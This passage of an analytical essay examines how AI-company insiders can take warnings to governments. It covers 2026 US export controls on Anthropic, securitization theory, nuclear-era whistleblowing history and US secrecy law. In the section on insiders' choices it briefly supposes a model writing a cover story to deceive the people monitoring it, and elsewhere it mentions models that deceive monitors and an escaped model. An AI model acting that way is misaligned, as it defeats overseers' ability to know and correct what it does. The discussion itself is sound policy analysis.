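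The letter to Anthropic was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs an export licence. Commerce has often used such letters for shipments of computer chip technology to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but never so broadly. Kessler said that Commerce can send one without the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that ordinary licence applications need.

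The letter cited a power to control emerging technologies and another to prevent exports that risk helping foreign military intelligence. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that using a model over the internet does not transfer the model to the user, and that Commerce had advised in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who worked with Arnold on AI whistleblowers, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

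Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the June action may have been legitimate. It objects that secret rules make abuse hard to detect. A president could delay one company's model while approving a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election. The article gives no evidence that either has happened, but people outside the process could not easily tell if it had.

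Some secrecy is reasonable. A lab that had the full benchmark could train its model to pass, and an attacker could learn which abilities the government worries about most. Semafor argues that the reviews are mainly useful for giving the government a head start on cyber threats, which it would want to keep private anyway. But officials could publish the procedure and still keep the test questions secret. Tech Policy Press suggests a public threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would at least know whether the review applies to them. A public threshold would also help insiders, since an engineer could then tell officials that a company had failed to submit a model it should have.

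### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Security agencies also buy and use AI, which creates a conflict of interest when an insider's concern is about that use. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to rule out using them for mass surveillance of Americans or to control autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can fairly argue that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how the armed forces act within the law. Anthropic could reply that the law had not kept up with what its models could do.

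When they failed to agree, the administration told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon also declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never before applied to an American business. The label barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. A day after the government acted, OpenAI signed its own contract to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to the Center for American Progress.

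An Anthropic engineer worried about surveillance would have had little reason to tell the Pentagon, which already knew about the company's objection and had punished the company for it. A court, a member of Congress or an inspector general would have been more independent.

The dispute also made the June controls harder to interpret. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, since no other lab had received such an order. Other facts suggest that revenge was not the whole explanation. Amazon had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic and no obvious wish to harm it, OpenAI had to delay a model two weeks later, and the controls ended within three weeks. Officials also told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. The government could settle much of the argument by publishing its reasons, but it has not released the letter's evidence.

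The conflict can arise even when an agency has no dispute with the company. On 5 June, three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum directing officials to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. The NSA defends American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so if it receives a report that a model has found a serious software flaw, it can either help the software's maker fix the flaw or keep the flaw secret and exploit it. The White House has a process for weighing those choices, but the person who reported the flaw has no vote in it.

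As far as outsiders can tell, the NSA put defence first in the encryption case. It asked the labs to pause and then told the public to upgrade. That is somewhat reassuring for an insider with a similar concern, but much less so if the concern is about what the NSA itself does with a model.

### Pasechnik and Alibek

Intelligence services have handled secret warnings about dangerous science before. Vladimir Pasechnik ran a Leningrad laboratory of Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In October 1989 he defected to Britain during a business trip to France. He revealed that Biopreparat was the centre of a huge biological weapons programme, which the Soviet Union had hidden while party to the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. The programme's scientists had worked on antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria.

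The people who debriefed Pasechnik could understand what he told them. One of them, Christopher Davis, was a doctor and biological weapons specialist in British defence intelligence. He recognised that plague, which spreads from person to person, made more sense as a weapon against whole populations than against soldiers on a battlefield. A newspaper would have struggled to check any of this, and publishing it might have exposed technical details.

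The British and American governments acted privately because they feared that a public accusation would weaken Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, and upset negotiations over nuclear weapons. In mid-1990 Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush each raised the programme with him. In January 1991 experts from the two countries visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied everything.

One of those hosts was Ken Alibek, then known as Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head. He later described how staff had cleaned laboratories and hidden equipment before the visits. According to his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*, Gorbachev had signed an order in 1990 to end the offensive work, but officials had added a passage requiring Biopreparat to keep its factories ready to resume production.

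Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and told American intelligence about a larger programme than Pasechnik had described. He said it had turned smallpox into a weapon and could produce anthrax by the ton. His job had let him see the work of many laboratories, while Pasechnik had mainly known his own. Some of Alibek's later claims, especially about engineered viruses, remain disputed.

Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, so private pressure was not the only cause. That September, Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to hold further inspections, but the arrangement broke down over the following years, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to the inspectors.

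The public first heard Pasechnik's account in early 1993, more than three years after he defected. Alibek spoke publicly in 1998, more than five years after he arrived. During those years, most doctors and legislators could not ask whether their countries were ready for the weapons the two men had described.

The private approach gained the governments access to Soviet laboratories and kept hazardous details out of the newspapers. But the Soviet officials who ran the programme, unlike the public, knew what Pasechnik had revealed, and they used the time before the visits to hide the evidence. An AI company that learns of a confidential report could similarly change its records. An insider who goes to a security agency should therefore give it a dated account of what the records show, so that investigators can tell if something later disappears.

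### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British government does most of its testing of advanced AI through the AI Security Institute, part of the civilian Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, works with the intelligence services on threats such as cyberattacks. But it is a research body that publishes much of its work, and it does not buy models for the armed forces.

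The institute tests unreleased models by agreement with the companies and has no power to fine a lab or stop a release. Anthropic had it test Fable's safeguards before launch. An insider who reported a weakness to the institute would reach people able to reproduce it, with little risk that they would abruptly shut a model down. But if the company ignored the institute, its staff would have to persuade ministers or another agency to act.

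British whistleblower law most readily protects reports to an employer or to bodies on an official list of "prescribed persons". An employee in London should check whether the institute is listed before writing to it.

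## How a warning becomes a national security matter

After Andy Jassy's warning about Fable 5, officials treated the jailbreak as a threat to the country rather than a product defect they could leave Anthropic to fix. Political scientists have studied how people make that choice, and their work helps explain why a warning can lead to measures the insider never asked for.

### The five parts of securitization

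In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a security matter not by nature but when a speaker with enough authority persuades an audience that survival is at stake. They called this process securitization. An attempt that fails to persuade the audience is only a securitizing move.

| Part | Meaning | June 2026 |
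|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Someone whose position makes the audience listen | Jassy, then the NSA and other officials |
| Threat | Whatever the speaker says endangers survival | Foreign adversaries with access to Fable 5 |
| Thing to be protected | Whoever or whatever might not survive | The United States |
| Audience | The people whose consent the measures need | Senior officials, mainly at the Commerce Department |
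| Exceptional measures | Steps that normal procedure would not allow | A 90-minute deadline, and a letter that skipped the usual sign-offs |

The fit is only approximate. The government has not published what officials told one another, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone spoke of survival.

Under the theory, threats can be real, but their size doesn't settle how governments respond to them. McDonald (2024), in *Emergency measures?*, gives the example of terrorism, which Western states made a security priority early this century although climate change is clearly the more fundamental threat to life.

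Audiences can also reject the claim that something is a security threat. American officials have presented Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as such a threat. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, argues that this will work only if European companies and governments accept the claim, and many of them have reasons not to, because they have commercial interests in the technology and good experiences with it.

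### Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

Most securitization aims to protect a state, but macrosecuritization aims to protect humanity as a whole. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, wrote his doctoral dissertation on why macrosecuritization so often fails. His abstract, reprinted in the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, starts from the fact that no world government can speak or act for humanity. The great powers therefore decide among themselves whether anyone acts on a threat to humanity.

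Sears describes two competing accounts of the threat. In one, the technology itself is the danger, and every country is safer if all of them hold back. In the other, the danger is that a rival gets the technology first, and the remedy is to get ahead. Which account leaders accept depends on the stability of the balance of power, the strength and interests of the domestic groups promoting each one, and leaders' existing beliefs about the threat. Macrosecuritization fails when leaders fear "the Other" more than the danger they share.

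He examined three cases: the attempt to control atomic energy (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (negotiated 1968–1972), and AI since 2014. The convention shows how hard it is to judge success, because the great powers agreed to ban a whole class of weapons and the Soviet Union then secretly built Biopreparat, a biological weapons program.

Three cases can't establish a general law, and the one about AI is unfinished. The theory is also partly circular. Sears counts macrosecuritization as a failure when states do too little to remove the danger, so it is true by definition that failure leaves people in danger. The claim that national rivalry causes the failure is the one worth testing. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) look for the cause in how people think about time instead. Talk of an existential threat implies that humanity's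 future may be finite, and they believe other scholars have largely overlooked this.

### The Einstein–Szilard letter

In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought a chain reaction might make a bomb of enormous power. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom, but hardly any politician understood what that could lead to. Szilard worked out a letter to President Roosevelt with two other Hungarian physicists, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller. Because he had no standing in Washington, he asked Albert Einstein to sign it.

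The letter, dated 2 August, said that such bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. It asked the president to appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, help them find money for experiments and secure a supply of ore. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, delivered it in October. According to Sachs, Roosevelt said the point was to see that "the Nazis don't blow us up".

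Einstein's letter to Roosevelt was close to an ideal securitizing move. Einstein had the authority, Germany was a believable threat, and the letter had to persuade only Roosevelt, who could order a response.

### Whether the letter caused the bomb

Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. The committee provided $6,000 for the physicists' materials and then moved slowly.

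British work did more to start a serious programme. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of one form of uranium, so an aircraft could carry it. A British committee concluded in the summer of 1941 that the weapon was feasible. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why nobody had responded, and learned that Briggs had put the committee's papers in a safe without showing his colleagues. Roosevelt backed a much larger effort that October, and in 1942 the Army took charge of what became the Manhattan Project.

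The letter therefore did not cause the programme in any strong sense. Britain reached the decisive result without it, and physicists in several countries had read about fission. The letter probably sped up the American work somewhat by giving Szilard and Enrico Fermi an official sponsor for early reactor experiments. Even a few months could have mattered, because the first test took place in July 1945, a month before Japan surrendered, and a slightly slower project might have finished after the war.

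The physicists soon lost control of the project they had helped start. In 1940 the Army refused Einstein clearance for secret work. By the end of 1944 American investigators had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project, which employed more than 100,000 people, continued. Joseph Rotblat, who had joined because he feared a German weapon, left the Los Alamos laboratory, but almost everyone else stayed.

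### The warnings of 1945

In March 1945 Szilard again tried to reach Roosevelt through Einstein, this time to warn him about a nuclear arms race after the war. Einstein signed a letter of introduction, though secrecy rules prevented Szilard from telling him what the warning was. Roosevelt died on 12 April, apparently without having read the letter.

In June 1945 a committee at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, argued against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. The Franck Report predicted that the United States could not keep its discoveries secret for long, and that a surprise attack would help set off an arms race. It proposed demonstrating the weapon in a desert or on a barren island before observers from many countries. Franck took the report to Washington, where officials told him that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was away. The report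 got as far as Stimson's office, with a note from Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago work, pointing out that it had not considered the lives the bomb might save. Four senior scientists, including Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, then advised that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war.

Szilard's petition of July 1945 did not get much further. Seventy scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge signed it, asking President Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had been told the surrender terms and given a chance to accept or refuse them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until 1 August, when Truman was in Germany, and the president never saw it. The Army then stopped Szilard from publishing it. The full text was first published in 1963.

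The Franck Report appealed to the national interest as well as to humanity. It pointed out that the United States, with so much of its population and industry in a few large cities, would fare badly in a nuclear war. So the 1939 letter's focus on a national enemy does not fully explain why Roosevelt listened to it and officials ignored the later warnings. The scientists' request had changed more than their language had. In 1939 they offered the government a weapon that an enemy might get first, but by 1945 they were asking it to hold back one that was nearly ready, and their request had to pass through the organisation building it.

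### The failure of international control

Once the war ended, the Manhattan Project scientists could speak in public. Groups at Los Alamos and other sites campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy, though their larger aim was international control. Congress created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1946.

In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, proposed an international body that would control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to negotiate, took a revised version to the United Nations in June. His version added penalties that no country could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and blocked the plan.

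*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those that study the Baruch Plan blame its failure on rising Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz covers, stress that Moscow saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. This fits Sears's account well, because a proposal to protect everyone failed once the Soviet Union saw it as giving the United States an advantage.

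*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a journal article that builds on Sears, adds a problem of timing. According to the summary in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb called for such drastic steps, and Stalin seems never to have considered them. By the time most people recognised the danger, societies had organised themselves around the weapons, and giving them up had become difficult. AI insiders may face the same problem, because fewer people will believe a warning given early, when it can change more.

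### Aschenbrenner and Futerman

In June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him, Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays predicting AI far more capable than people by the end of the decade. He had raised his concerns about OpenAI's security internally, but now he argued publicly that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He expected the government to take over the most advanced AI work in something like a new Manhattan Project.

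He argues for racing partly on safety grounds. He thinks that with a lead of one or two years, the United States could spend an extra six months making sure its systems were under control, but that a lead of one or two months would not leave enough time. Hatz describes a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues that gives this some support, because closely matched competitors pose particular dangers in the model.

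Gideon Futerman, who works on catastrophic risks, uses Sears's theory to argue that Aschenbrenner's essays help to create the race they predict. He counts 31 uses of "national security" in them and six of "humanity". He notes that Aschenbrenner worries most about China or another adversary stealing an advanced model. Futerman doubts that a government that thinks this way would ever use its lead to slow down. The Manhattan Project outlasted the German threat, and during the Cold War many American officials feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. He also objects that Aschenbrenner rejects a pause in AI development without giving reasons.

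Word counts are a poor guide to how an essay will affect its readers, and Futerman concedes that the national framing may persuade people more easily. His historical argument is much stronger. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on security officials winning a race and then choosing caution, and the history of the atomic bomb gives little reason to expect that.

### Whether a security takeover is inevitable

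In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper proposes that great powers deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The proposal does not fit neatly into either of Sears's stories, because it uses military threats to bring about restraint.

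A week later, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, the policy writer Anton Leicht challenged an assumption he found in both works, that security agencies are bound to take a leading role in advanced AI. Defence contracts for AI were still small, and private investors were paying for progress. Many of Trump's supporters in the technology industry wanted the government to keep out. Trump had presented Stargate, a $500 billion investment in computing for OpenAI, almost entirely in civilian terms.

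Leicht suspected that some people were predicting a takeover because they would gain from it. Established labs would find it easier to keep out competitors, and defence suppliers would win contracts. Safety advocates might get a hearing from Republicans who disliked regulating business. Others would then adjust their proposals to the expected takeover, which would help bring it about.

Leicht also set out the drawbacks of treating AI as a national security matter. Officials can dismiss outside experts for not having seen the secret evidence, and can remove important decisions from public debate. A commercial contest may turn into a military one, which tempts both sides to cut corners on safety. He thinks the change is irreversible, because budgets, contracts and secrets are hard to undo.

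Events since then have given his argument mixed support. The reluctance he saw in Washington had faded by the summer of 2026, as Executive Order 14409 and the export controls on Anthropic showed. But private companies still build and own the models. The government has also lifted those export controls, which shows that it can reverse a single measure, though the NSA has kept its role in the reviews.

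### Military safety standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of existential danger has made military AI less safe. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises the technology industry.

Their starting point is Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later studied how safe nuclear power had to be. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Starr thought experts should calculate risks and a democratic society should decide which to accept.

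Engineers still work with limits of this kind. On one scale for safety equipment, a system at the strictest level may fail no more than once in 10,000 times it is needed. A "safety case" is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system meets its limit in a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI labs now apply the term to broad claims, such as the claim that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without giving a number or naming a use. They say AI companies and safety groups then cite existential risk and a race with China to justify putting such models into military systems quickly.

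The complaint about vague terms is well founded, but the evidence that military standards have fallen is weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West's main example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that studied generative AI and was replaced by a unit for rapid experimentation, but they acknowledge that few details of its testing are available. They also treat dangerous AI capabilities as speculative, which was easier to defend in April 2025, before Mythos and the Hugging Face hack. Their paper still has a practical lesson for insiders, which is that a defence official who hears that a model is "safe" may assume it has met an engineering standard that nobody has applied.

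### What three governments mean by safety

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked for similar confusion between governments. They collected AI policy texts published between 2023 and 2025 in the European Union, the United States and China, and measured which words appear near "safety" more often than chance would explain. The word most strongly associated with it was "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. In Chinese, a single word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same term for different aims, with Europe certifying products, the United States trying to make systems reliable and China protecting social order.

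The American result looks fragile. Guo and Zhang counted words within a moving 15-word window, and their figures imply that "robustness" occurs only once in the American texts. They also accept that governments may not act as their documents suggest. For example, a reader of the American texts on sector-by-sector risk management would not have expected the export controls of June 2026.

### What security attention can bring

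Treating a risk as a national security matter can lead to agreements as well as arms races. Hatz relays an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the 1968 treaty limiting the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both stood to gain from keeping others from getting the bomb. Rivals whose national interests overlap may not need a shared concern for humanity to reach an agreement.

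Something similar may have happened when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, with the next meeting due by November. Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. They did this without agreeing about the danger. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, while Xi said that people must keep control of it.

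The agreement is still vague. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The governments may not even agree on a name for the technology. The White House said that both had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses the term AI.

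Mistrust could also limit what the channel achieves. Hatz describes Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. Sharing the more complex safety technologies required great trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A government that reported an escaped AI model might likewise have to reveal what the model could do.

It is also unclear whether security officials deserve the credit for the agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the channel in talks before the summit. But the agreement also followed weeks of public calls for stricter regulation, in which Jacob Coxon's resignation played a large part.

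### What the insider can choose

An insider can choose which threat to put first in a report. Suppose an engineer has seen a model write a cover story to deceive the people monitoring it. Opening the report with a warning that China may soon have a similar model gives the official reading it a reason to speed up AI development, while opening with the company's inability to tell what its own model is doing gives a reason to slow the company down. Both statements may be true. The insider has less choice with some concerns, such as the risk that foreign spies could steal a model, which is a foreign threat however the report is worded.

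An insider who asks for something limited, such as an independent test before release, gives officials an alternative to an emergency order. The insider should also describe what the model did instead of just calling it unsafe, because officials will attach their own meaning to that word.

The choice of recipient determines who can block a warning. Szilard's petition had to go through Groves, who wanted the bomb finished. Similarly, if an insider reported a concern about a military use of AI to the office responsible for that use, the office could block the report.

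An insider has much less influence over what officials already believe about a rival country or, as Jassy found, which parts of a warning they act on. The facts may also change after officials have acted on the warning. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb, but he could not have known that in 1939.

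## What classification does to a disclosure

An insider who tells an American security agency about a danger can usually still tell others what they knew beforehand. The government has no general power to make a private person's knowledge secret. But it can forbid the insider from sharing what the agency tells them, and it has special powers over nuclear weapons information, patent applications and exports. In 1945 the Army could stop Leo Szilard from publishing his own petition because he had written it while working on a secret government project. Few AI insiders work on secret government projects, though OpenAI and Google both have contracts with the Pentagon.

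| Legal tool | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Heaviest penalty for a leak | Does it cover what the insider already knew? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | An official's decision about information the government owns, commissioned or controls | Officials and contractors, though the Espionage Act can reach anyone | 10 years in prison | Usually not |
| Clearance agreement | A signature | The signer, for life | The same, plus loss of the clearance and of any earnings from the disclosure | Not if they learned it elsewhere |
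| Restricted Data | The subject: nuclear weapons or the material for them | Everyone | Life in prison, if the person meant to harm the United States | Yes |
| Patent secrecy order | A patent application that an agency considers harmful to national security | The inventor and others who know of the order | Two years in prison | Yes, as far as it describes the invention |
| Export controls | A licence requirement for a product or technology | Anyone who sends it abroad or releases it to a foreign national | 20 years in prison | Yes, but only the technology itself |

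### Ordinary classification

*Classified National Security Information*, President Obama's 2009 executive order, sets conditions for classifying information, two of which matter here. An authorised official must be able to describe how a leak would damage national security, and the government must own the information, control it, or have had it produced.

A lab's test results could easily meet the damage condition, since the order covers cryptology and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". But they would normally fail the ownership condition, because the company ran the tests for itself. If an insider hands over a report, officials can classify their own notes and analysis, and probably the copy in their files, but this doesn't give them control over what the insider remembers or the company's records.

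The position changes once the lab starts working for the government. Suppose an engineer tells the NSA in June that a model is getting better at breaking encryption, and in July the agency hires the lab to run more tests. The June results still belong to the company, but an official can classify the July ones. If a contractor's employees produce something they believe needs classifying, they must also protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

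The order bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, and from classifying basic research that has no clear link to national security. When only a small part of a document is secret, they should put that part in a separate annex where practicable, which would separate a warning from its hazardous details. These rules are good, but an insider would struggle to enforce them because the order's procedure for challenging a classification is open to people authorised to hold the information, and most lab employees have no clearance.

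Classification can also remove whistleblower protection. A federal employee who told the press about classified test results could not rely on the ruling that protected Robert MacLean.

The Espionage Act applies even to people who never promised to keep a secret. It forbids passing information "relating to the national defense" to someone not entitled to it. Courts have limited what that phrase covers. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), an appeals court reversed the espionage conviction of a man who had sent a German carmaker reports on the American aircraft industry, because he had used sources the military had never tried to restrict. An insider repeating a company's own test results could cite that ruling. The ruling would help less if an agency had already asked the company to keep those results secret.

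Prosecutors often avoid leak cases. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of how the United States might restrict dangerous AI, explains that a trial can reveal more secrets than the original leak, so agencies tend to punish leakers administratively. This offers insiders only limited reassurance, because the government has prosecuted people who disclosed surveillance programmes.

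### What a clearance adds

Anyone who receives a security clearance signs an agreement not to disclose classified information, including any they hear in conversation. Many intelligence employees must also submit their writing for review before publishing it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from the book, although the government had not claimed that it contained classified information.

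The duty to keep classified information secret depends on how a person learned it. In *Knopf v. Colby* (1975), a federal appeals court let the CIA censor a book by two former officials because they had acquired the classified information in their government jobs and had agreed to protect it. A lab engineer with a clearance may therefore have to keep quiet about a model's performance on the Pentagon's classified systems or on the government's classified AI benchmark. Secrecy law may still allow them to discuss a flaw they found in the commercial version, though their contract with the lab may forbid it.

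### Nuclear weapons information

The Atomic Energy Act created a category called Restricted Data for information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of material for them, and the use of that material to generate energy. The law treats this information as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, without an official having to decide that it is. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret".

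Zhang and Henderson point out in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the rule would apply even to a student who worked out the information alone. They give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who used public sources to design an atomic bomb on paper in 1976. The government classified his work. Sharing Restricted Data is a crime only if the person intends to harm the United States or help another country, or has reason to believe that someone will use the data that way. But the attorney general can ask a court to stop a person who is about to share it.

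A lab employee who gets a model to produce a workable bomb design may therefore hold a nuclear secret before telling anyone. Reporting it to the Department of Energy, which has specialists cleared to read it, adds no new restriction. Sending the transcript to California's attorney general is more awkward, because state officials don't normally have that clearance. SB 53 lists help with nuclear weapons among its catastrophic risks, so reports made under it may include evidence the attorney general isn't allowed to read. Prosecutors would have trouble showing that the employee expected a state official to harm the country, but it is still safer to tell the attorney general that the transcript exists without sending it.

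### The Progressive

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public material and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. An academic reviewer passed a draft to the department. The editors then sent the department the final version for comment, and the government sued to stop publication.

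Its lawyers accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that the danger lay in explaining "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". In March Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, which stopped the magazine from publishing while the case continued.

The order lasted about six months. On 16 September the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in the same state, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that covered much of the same material. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published its article in November. No higher court ruled on whether Warren was right.

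The government had stopped a private citizen from disclosing something he had worked out for himself, but others could work it out too, and it could not stop them all. That limit matters for AI, where several labs often reach similar results within months of each other. The editors had also asked the government for comments, which gave it time to sue.

### Whether a model can be born secret

Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act could apply to AI models. If a model explains how to build a nuclear bomb, its answer may be Restricted Data even if it only combined public sources, as Morland did. They distinguish between two kinds of model:

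- With a closed model, the company can filter what users see, so perhaps only the answers would be secret.
- With an open model, users can remove the filters, so the weights themselves might be secret from the moment training put the nuclear information into them.

Zhang and Henderson doubt that a company could successfully argue that it never had reason to believe anyone would use the information to harm the United States. Warren considered the "reason to believe" condition met once the government had shown that the information was dangerous, and AI companies have publicly warned that their models might help someone build a nuclear weapon.

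The argument is plausible for a model that reliably gives out unpublished designs, but it relies heavily on one unreviewed ruling about a magazine article. A judge might be much more reluctant to declare a product with millions of users a nuclear secret. If a judge did, every employee with access to the weights might need a clearance, and an insider who gave an outside evaluator a copy could be committing a crime. Zhang and Henderson themselves question whether restricting information is the right approach once ordinary people can use models that reconstruct it. They want the government to tell developers where the threshold is.

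They also think the federal act may override state laws on nuclear information. Their argument concerned SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but a company could try the same argument against the nuclear part of SB 53. The act would not affect most AI warnings, such as those about a model that deceives its monitors, breaks into computers or helps design a virus.

### Secrecy orders on patents

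A patent application has to explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. According to *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice from the US patent office (USPTO), the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 requires the patent commissioner to issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent if the head of an interested agency thinks publishing an application would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can renew it repeatedly.

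The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* counts 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. The patent office imposed 356 new ones that year, up from 125 the year before, and lifted 40. The Navy and Air Force requested most of the new orders, and the NSA requested only two. None of the new orders applied to a private inventor, compared with 25 in 2023. In 2011, the Federation reported 143 new orders, then the most since 1998.

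Inventors may not learn why an agency objected. According to Nestor (2026) in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, the current list of sensitive subjects is classified. The most recent readable version, from 1971, includes inflatable boats and solar generators.

This law will rarely affect an insider because it covers patent applications, not safety warnings. It could if a lab tried to patent, for example, a method for breaking a widely used form of encryption. An order would then bind the company and any employees who knew about it. Those employees might need a permit to describe the method to a civilian regulator.

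Nestor argues that secrecy orders on private inventors may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Hardly any court has considered the question. In one case, the inventors of a defence against heat-seeking missiles sued the Air Force after it had lifted a secrecy order that had hardly let them discuss their invention. A court held in 2015 that they could no longer challenge the order on free speech grounds, because it no longer restricted their speech.

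The government sometimes refuses secrecy even when an inventor asks for it. Nestor describes a man who applied to patent a cheap way to enrich uranium and requested a secrecy order, but the Defense and Energy departments declined. In 2007 a court rejected his attempt to force one, finding the threat "too remote and generalized". An insider who wants a dangerous method kept secret can't assume that an agency will classify it.

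### The cryptographers and the NSA

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing in a personal capacity, warned a professional society of engineers that presenting cryptography papers at an upcoming conference might break arms export rules. Stanford's lawyers were worried enough that Martin Hellman, a professor there, presented his students' papers for them. The next year the NSA obtained secrecy orders on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and a voice scrambler invented by a group in Seattle. Davida and the Seattle group complained publicly, and the government lifted both orders within months.

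The agency's legal position was weak. In 1978 the Justice Department's lawyers advised that using the export rules to stop cryptographers from sharing scientific ideas was unconstitutional. Patent law did not help the agency suppress journal articles either. Nestor quotes the NSA's director as saying that if the inventor had published in an academic journal instead, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order".

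That director, Bobby Ray Inman, sought a compromise. In February 1981, a study group set up by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers also avoided the agency's funding. Leonard Adleman, who had helped invent a widely used encryption method, said in 1980 that he would not accept NSA money, which might have given the agency a claim on his results.

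The administration took a similar approach in 2026 when it asked AI labs to pause their work on encryption. But a lab employee has less freedom than Davida, who as a professor could turn down the NSA's request and publish. If a company agrees to stay silent, its confidentiality agreement binds its employees even though no official has classified anything. For most AI insiders, that agreement is probably a bigger obstacle to speaking than secrecy law.

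### Export controls

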